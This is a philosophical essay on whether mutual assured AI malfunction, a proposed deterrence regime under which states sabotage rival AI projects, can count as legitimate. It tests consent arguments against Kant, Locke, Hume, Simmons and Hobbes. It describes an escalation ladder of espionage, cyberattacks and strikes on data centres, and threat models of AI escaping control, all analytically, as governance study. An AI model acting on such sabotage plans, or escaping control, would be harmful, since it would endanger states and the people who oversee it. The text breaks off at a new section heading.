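# Does mutual vulnerability make mutual assured AI malfunction legitimate?

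## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and what would make it legitimate?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which leading states expect their rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one state dominance or to escape control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), introduced the idea. They modelled the name and part of the reasoning on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first.

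Critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) have mostly asked whether the standoff would hold, not whether it would be right. The symmetry of the threat seems to be a reason to think it would be right. If one state forcibly shut down every other state's AI projects and kept its own running, most people would call that domination. Under MAIM, every leading state lives under the same threat that it poses to the others, and none has plainly refused the arrangement. Perhaps, then, no state dominates another, and the arrangement is legitimate in a way that policing by a single state could never be. This reasoning combines several different arguments, and separating them requires a fairly exact account of the proposal.

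### The proposal

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It warns of two dangers that could follow if one state raced to build such AI.

One is that the state would succeed. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons so fast that its rivals' nuclear deterrents might stop working. Strategists call the resulting position a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers it deeply uncertain whether AI could technically provide such an advantage, but still expects the threat to weigh more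 with foreign security officials as AI improves, because they fear for their country's survival.

The other worry is that the state would lose control of the AI it had built. This would endanger everyone, including the state's allies and its own citizens.

Both dangers arise from what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If thousands of AI systems did research at machine speed, a small lead could become a very large one, and the humans nominally in charge would see less and less of what was going on. MAIM's main aim is to deter this activity, which is now less remote than when the paper was written. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering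 now depends on AI coding agents.

A rival government watching a recursion begin could not tell which of the two dangers was coming, but either would threaten it. Promises would not help much. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that little a state says beforehand can bind it once it has a decisive advantage, because the usual pressures that make states keep their word would no longer work on it. According to this argument, rivals will therefore sabotage the project rather than wait.

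Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the means as a ladder that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on AI facilities, though they think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. The top rung is wider hostilities that have nothing specifically to do with AI. A maiming attack is any cyber or physical attack on these rungs that aims to disable a rival's AI project. The steps are graded so that a government can start low, showing its alarm and giving the other side time to stop or negotiate before anyone does something irreversible.

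The authors also argue that MAIM is already the default condition, whether or not states like it. Advanced AI projects are large, conspicuous, costly and poorly guarded, so in their view leading states already have both the motive and the means to sabotage one another. To keep this condition stable, they recommend that states make the escalation ladder explicit, talk to each other about where the limits lie, and avoid hardening their projects so thoroughly that rivals could no longer reach them, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to hold only for some years, until states can move to something they can verify.

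MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation against a state that has already attacked, whereas a maiming attack hits a state that has attacked nobody, because of what its project may lead to. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) criticised the parallel early on. In Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, the objection is that retaliation is unreliable and that it is difficult to know who carried out an attack. They reply that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor attribution, since it works by stopping the project, not by punishing it afterwards. The reply is fair as a point about strategy, but it makes MAIM harder to justify morally, because an order that depends on force against states that have not yet harmed anyone needs more justification than one that uses force only in response to force.

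### Any rival may act, and nobody need sign

Two features of the proposal bear on legitimacy more than all the rest.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its AI project if *any* rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. The states do not vote on the matter or share a standard for what counts as unacceptable, and no body hears the accused state's side. Everyone's AI research is therefore limited to what the most anxious state capable of sabotage can tolerate.

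If any one state can decide to carry out a maiming attack, each state that joins the standoff makes a wrongful attack more likely, even if none of them is careless. Suppose, for illustration, that five states can each attack, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China are both prone to fail in observing each other's frontier AI work, and that one way of failing is to read normal activity as a threat and sabotage it needlessly.

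Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say their measures would reduce the danger by tying sabotage to a recognisable activity (recursion) and by keeping governments talking about the rest. They add that vague thresholds can deter well. Even if they are right, these points address only the complaint that the trigger is unstable, not the complaint that a state might lose a harmless project on another government's say-so.

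The trigger is also available to states that could never win the race themselves. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME article that presented the proposal to general readers, says that the United States might threaten a Chinese project and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might respond to an American one in the same way. It also says that Putin has little chance of getting the technology first. Delaney concludes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete. Even if all states have the same right to sabotage, some may have less to lose from it than others.

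The other feature is the absence of any treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in MAIM's ability to stabilise relations between states without long negotiations, and say that states need only collectively recognise the situation they are in. Hendrycks and Khoja later say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

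Recognising a situation does not amount to agreeing to it. Suppose two neighbours know that each can cut off the other's water. That knowledge will probably make them careful, and it may keep the peace for decades, but it does not commit either of them to accepting the loss of their water. Shared recognition consists of beliefs about one another's powers and fears, while an agreement changes what the parties owe each other. The minimal form of the proposal provides only shared recognition, so anyone who calls MAIM legitimate because states have accepted it has to find an agreement elsewhere.

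### A forecast and a recommendation

It is easy to move from predicting a situation to accepting it as legitimate. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noticed a version of this in the early debate and separated two claims. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that threats and acts of sabotage will stop a state from building superintelligence on its own. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that people try to bring about such a standoff, because the safest likely path is one on which the United States and China advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage. The original proposal defended both.

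For the prediction Delaney gives a number. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China is the rival, and breaks the argument into three steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power. He puts the chance at about 70%.
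- Given that expectation, China carries out maiming attacks, and they work, where "work" means delaying American AI development by at least six months. About 60%.
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. About 60%.

Multiplying 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives roughly a 25% chance that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. This figure is tentative because the inputs are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney acknowledges that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. He treats as a separate question whether a standoff, once established, would last for years or end with a country secretly rushing to build superintelligence.

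Still, Delaney's estimate of one in four seems inconsistent with the claim that MAIM is already the default. Both can be true if the claim is that governments have the motive and means, while the estimate is about whether they will act and to what effect. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they will act. Policymakers who have never met a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to end a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they allow that a government that could plainly see its rival's leading AI systems undergoing an intelligence explosion might accept the risk of nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than permanent inferiority.

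In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) are similarly guarded. They describe much the same situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", as one of four courses the world might take. They say it depends on AI projects being secure enough to stop terrorists from stealing from them, but not so secure that rival states can't watch and disable them. Today's enormous computing facilities make that plausible, but a change in how developers train AI could end it.

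MAIM can be legitimate because states accept it only if there is something for them to have accepted. A state's silence might suggest acceptance if MAIM describes an existing order. But if it describes a contingency that has perhaps one chance in four of making any real difference, the government may be silent only because it has not thought about it or does not believe it.

Delaney presents the recommendation as a comparison of three outcomes. In the first, sabotage escalates into nuclear war. In the second, sabotage succeeds, and the value of that outcome is the chance of solving the alignment problem (making AI reliably do what people intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. In the third, China does not attack, and the value is the chance of solving alignment in a hurry, multiplied by the value of a future that the United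 States dominates. Which outcome is best depends on how bad one thinks nuclear war would be, how hard alignment is, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

Even if they did not differ, and MAIM came out best, it would not follow that a particular government had the right to disable another country's laboratories. A neighbour might run your household finances better than you do and still have no authority to run them. "Normative MAIM" is a claim about which path is safest, whereas normative legitimacy concerns who may do what to whom.

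### Lawful, accepted, justified

People who call an international arrangement legitimate may mean that it is lawful, that the parties accept it, or that it is justified. The case for MAIM often seems stronger than it is because people treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Legality is the narrowest sense of legitimacy. A maiming attack is legal if it breaks no rule of international law, whatever anyone thinks of it. Acceptance means that the parties treat an arrangement as workable or rightful. Political scientists also call this sociological legitimacy, and the idea goes back to Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Weber, a regime is legitimate when those who live under it have a certain faith in it. An actor has normative legitimacy if it is justified in exercising power over others, whether or not they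 believe it is.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes having the right to rule from being believed to have it. When people argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they disagree about whether it has that right, not about how many people think it does. The paper also rejects the view that an international body is legitimate if states created it by consent under the recognised procedures of international law, because many of the consenting states are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. If formal, recorded consent by states does not guarantee legitimacy, an unspoken understanding among a few of them has a weaker claim to it.

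Buchanan and Keohane also separate legitimacy from self-interest. A state can benefit from going along with an institution and still ask whether it is legitimate. So even if every leading state were better off in the MAIM standoff than in an open race, that would not show that none of them can object. Mutual benefit gives each state only a prudential reason to go along, which lapses as soon as its interests change. But they insist that legitimacy demands less than full justice, because requiring a perfectly just order before supporting any order would make progress towards justice impossible. MAIM therefore need not be fair in every respect to be legitimate.

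Buchanan and Keohane's account fits MAIM imperfectly, since they were writing about bodies that issue rules, and MAIM has no such body to hold a "right to rule". A better fit is the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Rawls and Arthur Ripstein, that legitimacy is primarily about the justification of coercive power, which MAIM certainly involves. If one government disables another's AI project, the practical questions are whether it has wronged the other state, and whether that state has any reason to accept the act besides fear of the consequences. Buchanan and Keohane would want that reason to be independent of content, meaning that it should hold even if the injured state thinks its rival misjudged the danger in this instance. In Delaney's third step, the United States backs down out of fear of a world war. If MAIM were legitimate, the United States would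 also have a reason other than fear.

### Kissinger's definition

Henry Kissinger gives the clearest statement of legitimacy as acceptance in *A World Restored*, his study of the settlement after the Napoleonic wars. He warned that legitimacy, as he used the word, "should not be confused with justice". He meant an international agreement about which arrangements are workable and which aims and methods of foreign policy are permissible. An order is legitimate in this sense when all the major powers accept its framework, at least to the extent that none is dissatisfied enough to try to overthrow it, as Germany did after Versailles. Kissinger finished the work as a doctoral student in 1954, and Classics of Strategy's essay *Henry Kissinger, A World Restored* records that he thought its lessons applied to the nuclear age, when many of his colleagues found the subject quaint.

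Much of Kissinger's book seems to fit MAIM. He held that a stable order rests on the relative security, and therefore the relative insecurity, of its members. If one power were absolutely secure, all the others would be absolutely insecure. A state that sought a decisive advantage through superintelligence would be seeking absolute security, and MAIM would keep every leading state a little insecure so that none became helpless. Kissinger also expected each member of an accepted order to find it somewhat unjust, and thought that this general, tolerable discontent helped hold the order together.

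On present evidence, MAIM does not meet his standard. His definition requires agreement about permissible methods, and the great powers have not agreed that they may sabotage each other's AI industries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for a US national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI systems, with credible commitments to respond with economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap. This is advice, not government policy, but a country that followed it would be announcing that it regards sabotage as a hostile act requiring a response, which is hard to reconcile with accepting sabotage as part of the rules. Barnett and Scher list international legitimacy among the advantages of a jointly built "off switch" for AI development, but not among those of the sabotage scenario, which their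 table gives as slower AI development and little need for cooperation.

Citing Kissinger in support raises a deeper problem. He wrote that a revolutionary order "identifies the just with the physically possible", whereas a legitimate one lets ideas of justice limit what is possible. Mutual vulnerability, in which each party can seriously harm the other and neither can prevent it, is a fact about what is physically possible. Inferring directly from it that the parties are permitted to harm each other is the kind of reasoning he thought typical of orders without legitimacy. Even on the least demanding definition of legitimacy available, mutual vulnerability is not enough without a further premise.

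### From symmetry to legitimacy

MAIM's defenders want to improve on one-sided enforcement, in which a state or bloc forcibly stops others' projects while its own are not open to the same treatment. The American use of force against Iran's nuclear programme is an example, since the United States keeps a large nuclear arsenal of its own and Iran has no means of using force against it in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to that campaign because both stop a dangerous project before it is complete. The comparison is apt in that respect, but MAIM's enforcers are also exposed to enforcement. If MAIM is legitimate where one-sided enforcement is not, that exposure must be the reason.

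Mutual vulnerability might make mutual assured AI malfunction legitimate in several ways. The most direct is consent. States that knowingly leave their projects open to sabotage, and don't object, have perhaps given tacit consent, which is real consent expressed through conduct rather than words. A weaker variant appeals to hypothetical consent, which a state would give under certain stated conditions but has not given. Consent has long been considered a source of legitimate power. John Locke accepted both tacit and express consent, but he did not think consent was sufficient, since it could not legitimate an authority that set aside natural law.

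A second route to legitimacy is historical precedent. The nuclear powers lived with mutual vulnerability for decades, and if that became a legitimate order without anyone designing it as one, MAIM might too. A third route is acquiescence, the principle by which international law sometimes treats silence as acceptance when a protest was called for and possible. States have been fairly quiet about a good deal of sabotage. The fourth route is fairness, which requires no agreement. Perhaps a burden that falls equally on all the leading states gives none of them grounds for complaint.

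Self-defence differs from the other justifications because it does not depend on mutual vulnerability. If a bid for dominance wrongfully threatens other states, the state making it may forfeit its protection against sabotage. Its rivals would then be permitted to act even if no one had consented and they were not vulnerable to sabotage themselves. If this argument succeeds, it would also justify some one-sided enforcement.

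This is also the argument that MAIM's proponents make. When Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that the threat of sabotage can be a proportionate and justifiable response to it. Their other main argument is that a structured standoff is less likely to end in war than an unstructured race. They also predict that norms will adapt, and that as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, governments will find it easy to justify disrupting a rival's bid for it. But they do not suggest that states already accept sabotage, or that such acceptance would justify it. They never argue in their reply that states have consented to be sabotaged. The argument that MAIM is legitimate because its members are all exposed and none has refused is therefore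 a reconstruction from features of the proposal that its proponents use for other purposes.

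## Does staying open to sabotage amount to consent?

No leading state has signed up to MAIM. But each keeps building large AI facilities that its rivals can reach, and each keeps the means of reaching theirs. Someone might reasonably think that governments which behave like this have accepted the situation, much as a person who sits down at a card table accepts the rules of the game. Set out in steps, the argument is:

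1. Each leading state knows that its rivals can sabotage its AI projects.
2. Each could protest, harden its projects or leave the race.
3. Each instead leaves its projects exposed and keeps the same power over the others.
4. A party that knowingly stays in an arrangement it could have rejected, and keeps the advantages, accepts its terms.
5. So each leading state has accepted the terms of MAIM, and a rival that sabotages its project within those terms does it no wrong.

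The first three premises concern what governments know and do, so evidence can count for or against them. The fourth is a moral principle, without which the argument only describes a standoff.

Premise 3 supports the argument less than it seems to. Keeping the power to harm others does not express a willingness to suffer the same harm. Major governments send spies abroad and imprison foreign spies caught at home. That may be hypocritical, but we don't infer from it that these governments consent to being spied on.

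### Kant's lawless condition

The best-known precursor of this argument is Immanuel Kant's, which does not rely on actual consent. In section 42 of *The Science of Right* (W. Hastie's translation of the 1797 *Doctrine of Right*), Kant considers people who live side by side without a common law or judge. He says that none of them has to leave another's possessions alone unless the other gives a matching guarantee, or wait for an actual attack before using force against neighbours who already pose a threat. As long as they all intend to stay in this condition, they do each other no wrong even when they fight, because whatever holds for one holds equally for the other, "as if it were so by mutual agreement".

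Kant applies this to states in section 54. In section 56 he adds that in such a condition a formidable growth in one state's power can justify an attack by a weaker neighbour, and he bases the balance of power on this. He was thinking of territory, but the same argument applied to computing power is close to MAIM.

His next claim is much less helpful to MAIM's defenders. He says that these people, though they do each other no wrong, are in "the highest state of wrong" because they are willing to remain in a condition where nobody is secure against violence. He judges states the same way. No state is wronged, but the condition is wrong in the highest degree, and neighbouring states have a duty to leave it.

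An example of Kant's shows how he can hold both views. An army takes a fortress on agreed terms, then breaks them and mistreats the garrison as it marches out. If the same thing later happens to that army, it has no grounds for complaint. But Kant thinks both acts are wrong in the highest degree, because they hand everything over to violence and destroy the rights of people in general. Equal exposure may therefore deprive a state of grounds for complaint without giving its rival a right to attack.

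The words "as if" also matter because they make the agreement only a comparison. Kant infers from the parties' being in the same position that neither can complain, without claiming that they have agreed to anything. In section 46 he does appeal to the maxim that no wrong is done to the willing, but there he is discussing people who make law together, where all decide the same thing about each. States in a standoff each decide alone what to do to the others.

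In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) says that for Kant the basic question of political authority is how one person can change what others are entitled to do while respecting everyone's right to be independent of another's choice. Better behaviour would not answer this question, because even well-disposed states would each act on what seemed right to them, and they would have no competent judge to decide between them when they disagreed over whether a project was dangerous.

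MAIM's defenders can reply to Kant that they mean the standoff to be temporary, so they are not asking states to stay in a lawless natural condition for good. Kant leaves room for this in section 57, where he says that states may wage war only in ways that keep open the possibility of leaving that condition. But he also forbids methods that would destroy the trust needed for a lasting peace, including the use of spies. His ban on spying looks too strict today, since intelligence about a rival's weapons can make an agreement with that rival easier to trust. His worry applies better to covert sabotage, because governments that expect it have reason to suspect a rival whenever a project goes wrong.

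### A risk, a rule or an attack

Premise 5 is about accepting "the terms", and whether it is true depends largely on what those terms are. A government that builds a data centre in the open knowingly risks an attack by a rival, but taking that risk is not the same as consenting to the attack. Similarly, a robber still wrongs someone who walks home through a rough part of town knowing they may be robbed.

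A government might instead consent to a rule, such as that any leading state may disable another's project once that project begins an intelligence recursion. Such consent would be valuable because it would cover even attacks the victim thought mistaken, just as club members who agree to majority decisions have to accept the votes they lose. But the rule would have to specify what activity triggers it, what methods it permits, and who decides whether a project has triggered it. In MAIM's minimal form, the rule would be that any state may disable another's project whenever it is sufficiently worried. A government could conceivably agree to that, but it would be strange to infer such an agreement from where it puts its data centres.

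Consent to a particular attack, like a patient's consent to an operation, would be the hardest kind to dispute. But the government would have to know about the attack in advance and be free to refuse it, and neither is possible when the attack is covert.

The consent argument therefore needs consent to a rule, which is a bigger commitment than it may appear. *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons 1979), a leading critique of the idea that citizens consent to their governments, defines consent in the strict sense as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. The person consenting is then obliged not to interfere when the other uses that right. If the United States had consented to MAIM in this sense, it would wrong China by fighting off a Chinese cyberattack that kept to the rule. Probably no one believes that. Hendrycks and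 Khoja's only reason for advising against heavy hardening is stability, and they do not suggest that a government breaks its word by defending a data centre.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

John Locke faced a similar problem, because he held that legitimate government depends on consent, and most people seem never to have given any. In the *Second Treatise of Government* he therefore counted much ordinary conduct as tacit consent. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or merely travels on its roads has consented to its government and must obey its laws. Simmons reads him as holding that the traveller's intentions make no difference.

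If Locke was right, a state might consent to MAIM just by building AI within reach of its rivals. But critics have long complained that his account makes consent automatic, so that even people under the worst tyranny consent to it by staying. Locke could reply that consent to a tyrant does not bind, but then he would have to judge governments by their quality as well as by consent. George Klosko's *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* finds that later attempts to rescue tacit consent have also failed. Tacit consent creates an obligation only if it is knowing and voluntary, and it rarely is both.

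Treating exposure as consent would likewise imply that states consent to far too much. States leave their bridges, ports and power stations where rivals can reach them. If that counted as consent to an attack, nearly every state would have consented to nearly every attack that anyone could carry out on it.

A defender could answer that AI projects are special because everyone understands what exposing them means. Shared understanding would help, since Simmons allows that almost any act can express consent given suitable conventions, as raising a hand does at an auction. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that people do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. Until they do, no convention makes building a data centre above ground a way of giving a rival permission to attack it.

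David Hume makes a different objection in *Of the Original Contract*. He says that a person can give implied consent only if he believes the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages cannot freely choose to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left. That man does not freely consent to the captain's rule by staying on board.

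One might object that the United States and China chose their position. Nobody made them build frontier AI, and they had far more choice than Hume's poor peasant, who cannot realistically leave his country. Hume thinks the truest tacit consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country knowing beforehand what its ruler and laws are like, and this is the example that would suit MAIM best. A government that approved a huge new data centre after reading the proposal for MAIM might look a little like this settler.

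The comparison is limited because the settler could have stayed at home and had actual laws to learn about. A government that read the proposal would have learned what three private citizens expected states to do, and that MAIM is supposed to be the default whether or not states like it. If that is right, a government cannot end MAIM by disliking it, and by Hume's test a government does not consent by putting up with something it believes it cannot change.

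### When does silence count?

Tacit consent is still possible in ordinary life. Simmons imagines a company chairman who tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members have consented to the change just as if they had said yes, and must turn up on Tuesday.

Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent. The person must know that consent is in question. There must be a reasonable period for objecting, by means that the person understands, and it must be clear when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and it must not have extremely harmful consequences. If the chairman of a meeting told members to object by cutting off an arm, we could not infer consent from their silence. But members who kept quiet because the chairman made them nervous, or because they wanted a lift to the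 station, would still have consented.

Writers disagree about whether the government of a state with several very large data centres above ground knows that consent is in question. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American security analysts understand the dangers and the incentives for sabotage, and that we should assume Chinese analysts do too. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project at the RAND research institute, thinks that neither side currently sees the race this way. He says American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He also doubts premise 1, because he thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

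Mazarr may underestimate what a few well-placed attacks could do, and intelligence services may know more than officials say in public. But the condition would fail even if every minister in Washington and Beijing had studied MAIM closely, because Simmons requires people to know that their consent is being sought, not just that others can hurt them. The board members in his example know that the chairman is asking them something, whereas no government has proposed MAIM to the others and invited objections.

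For the same reason there has been no period for objecting and no moment at which it closed. This matters in practice because the situation keeps changing. A government that says nothing while AI systems assist human researchers has not thereby said anything about what its rivals may do when AI systems design their successors unaided. (International law has its own test for when a state's silence counts, and it also turns on whether circumstances called for a protest.)

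The three options in premise 2 differ on the next condition, that objecting should be reasonably easy. Hardening is slow. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building a data centre underground takes three to five times longer. If an ordinary one took two years, the buried one would take six to ten, and a government that began today might finish long after the race was over. Hendrycks and Khoja add that data centres are so large, and give off so much heat, that developers cannot easily put them underground, and that defending against the various forms of sabotage would make a state much less competitive. Hardened data centres would also still depend on an exposed supply chain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American AI relies on foreign suppliers open to surveillance or sabotage, with chip fabrication and packaging largely done in Taiwan, and that bringing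 the supply chains home will take years the country may not have.

A great power can afford an expensive building, so cost alone would not excuse its failure to object. Lack of time is a better excuse. If the only way to refuse sabotage takes a decade, and the sabotage may happen within a few years, then not having refused is weak evidence of consent.

Leaving the race is technically easy, since a government can order its companies to stop, but it fails Simmons's last condition. MAIM rests on the claim that a state left behind could end up at its rival's mercy. A defender who uses this fear to explain why states would sabotage each other cannot also treat leaving the race as a reasonable way to refuse consent.

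Hardening may also bring on the harm it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its AI development and ignores demands for transparency and negotiation while its rivals escalate, those rivals will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions and may justifiably consider what to do next. A government that hardened its projects openly and invited inspectors, rather than refusing to talk, would be in a better position. Still, a state hardly accepts its exposure to sabotage freely if its rivals would treat an attempt to end it as grounds for escalation.

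The remaining way to refuse consent is to protest, which is easy. A foreign ministry could announce tomorrow that it regards any attack on its AI facilities as unlawful and does not accept MAIM. The ease of protesting is the strongest part of the case for consent, because a government that strongly objected to an arrangement would probably say so at some point. But governments rarely protest merely because others could harm them, and it would be odd to protest against a policy that no state has announced. A protest might also reveal how worried the government was, or how far its own project had got.

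### Looser tests

Perhaps Simmons asks for too much. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an online note, the philosopher Joseph Raz thought so in at least one respect: he does not require people to intend to take on an obligation. They need only act in the belief that their act will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. His example is a park with a notice at the gate saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People usually go in just to enjoy themselves, but they know that entering means agreeing to the rules.

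On Raz's account, a state could consent to MAIM without wanting to. But there would have to be something like the notice, and officials would have to believe that approving a data centre gave China or the United States permission to disable it. It seems very unlikely that any of them believe this. Even tacit consent is a morally significant choice, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Officials who decide where to build a data centre are choosing between sites, energy supplies and completion dates, and there is no reason to think they are also choosing whether to give up a right.

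The most promising recent defence defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) proposes this definition instead of deriving tacit consent from residence, as Locke did. Cíbik is writing about citizens and the system that rules them, who have a much closer relationship than rival states do. But the idea fits the claim that nobody has plainly refused MAIM, and it gives the defender a definite question to investigate, namely whether the leading states have actively dissented.

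### Is hardening a refusal?

Official statements provide some evidence that they have, though none of it is decisive. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a Biden administration memorandum on critical infrastructure security designated data centres as a critical part of American infrastructure. The United States had mostly treated AI data centres like any others, without separate cybersecurity requirements. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, commits the state to protecting critical information infrastructure against attack and sabotage from inside or outside the country. Both commitments are general and predate MAIM, so neither government was replying to the proposal, but each was claiming the right to defend facilities that MAIM would leave open to attack.

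American policy groups want AI infrastructure to be better protected. ARI (2026) argues that the President must designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, partly because so many other sectors depend on models from a handful of companies. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls data centres increasingly valuable targets for physical attack and urges Congress to deal with their worst vulnerabilities. These groups do not speak for the United States, but they show the direction of the advice it is getting.

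A state that protects a facility is not necessarily refusing to let others attack it. Boxers guard their faces but still accept that their opponents may hit them. A government may also harden a data centre against criminals or terrorists, as MAIM's proponents want. So a defender of MAIM could say that the leading states accept a contest in which rivals may sabotage each other, and are simply trying to do well in it.

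Unlike boxing, MAIM relies on the participants staying vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* asks states to leave their AI projects within reach of rivals. A boxer can raise his guard and still be playing the game, but a state that buried all its data centres would be withdrawing the vulnerability MAIM depends on. Secrecy can have the same effect, since rivals cannot time an attack on a project they cannot see. A state that hardened and hid its projects to put them beyond rivals' reach would therefore be refusing MAIM in the most important way, even if it never protested.

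*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper from April (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), recommends something close to this for the United States. "Rideout" means getting through the transition to artificial general intelligence without disaster, whatever course it takes. The paper recommends making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than betting on winning the race or restricting the pace of AI. The aim is to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Like MAIM, the strategy draws on the Cold War, but it takes a different lesson, that a state is safer when it can absorb an attack.

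Mazarr's plan is similar. He proposes hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the American AI system so that no pre-emptive strike on it could succeed, along with mutual pledges not to pre-empt. If Washington adopted either plan to make Chinese sabotage fail, it would be hard to maintain that the United States accepted MAIM. But these are recommendations by individual researchers, and they do not show that the government has rejected MAIM.

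The record is mixed on Cíbik's test. No leading state has rejected MAIM by name, so a defender can say that none has plainly refused it. But the United States and China have both said that they will protect critical infrastructure, and neither has said that a rival may attack it for a good enough reason, which makes it hard to describe their position as consent.

### Consent under threat

Even if a government announced that it accepted MAIM, it would do so while its rivals were threatening to disable its AI industry, and we usually think threats undermine consent.

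Thomas Hobbes disagreed, arguing in *Leviathan* (1651) that covenants made from fear are binding where no common power forbids them. A man who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it, and a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one must keep it. Hobbes also thought that agreement could be inferred from silence or a failure to act. Both views would help a defender of MAIM argue that a state consents to sabotage by staying open to it, even if it does so from fear.

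Even so, Hobbes gives less support than this suggests. He says that the weaker prince is bound unless some new and just cause of fear arises. A rival's sudden breakthrough in AI would probably be such a cause, so the obligation might lapse just when MAIM needed it. He also held that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void. He was thinking of individuals facing death, wounds or imprisonment, and a state may survive the loss of a data centre. But if governments see superintelligence as a matter of survival, as *Superintelligence Strategy* says they do, a promise to let a rival's attack succeed looks a lot like one that Hobbes would consider void.

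Most later writers reject his view of fear. Locke thought that promises extorted by force, without right, do not bind. Simmons says that coerced consent creates no obligation, whether we call it unreal or real but not binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force.

Threats undermine consent even when both sides make them. If two shopkeepers threaten to burn down each other's shops, and both then promise to close on Sundays, both have promised under duress.

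Hobbes did have a point, though. States often make peace out of fear, and if fear alone cancelled their agreements, few wars could end by treaty. It also matters whether the other side had a right to do what it threatened. A company that settles a dispute to avoid having its windows broken has acted under duress, but settling to avoid a lawsuit is not duress, because the other side has a right to sue.

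This means that the rival's consent does little to justify sabotage. A state that has a right to sabotage a dangerous rival project does not need consent, and if it has no such right, consent that it extracts by threatening sabotage is not binding.

Two governments might agree to mutual limits because both feared losing control of AI, or feared a third state's project, and not because either had threatened the other. Sailors who agree to throw their cargo overboard in a storm are likewise afraid, but they are not coercing one another. An agreement made for such reasons could well be binding, but it would have to be an actual agreement rather than silent acceptance, and each side would have to be free to decline it without bringing on the attack it feared.

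An arrangement's injustice would not by itself cancel consent to it. John Rawls argued that unjust institutions are a kind of extortion, so consent to them cannot bind. Simmons replies that an institution may treat others unjustly and still leave me free to accept or reject it, just as I can make a binding promise to a villain. Unfairness to states outside MAIM would be a serious objection to it, but the leading states could not cite that unfairness to show that they had not consented.

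### What states would accept, or ought to accept

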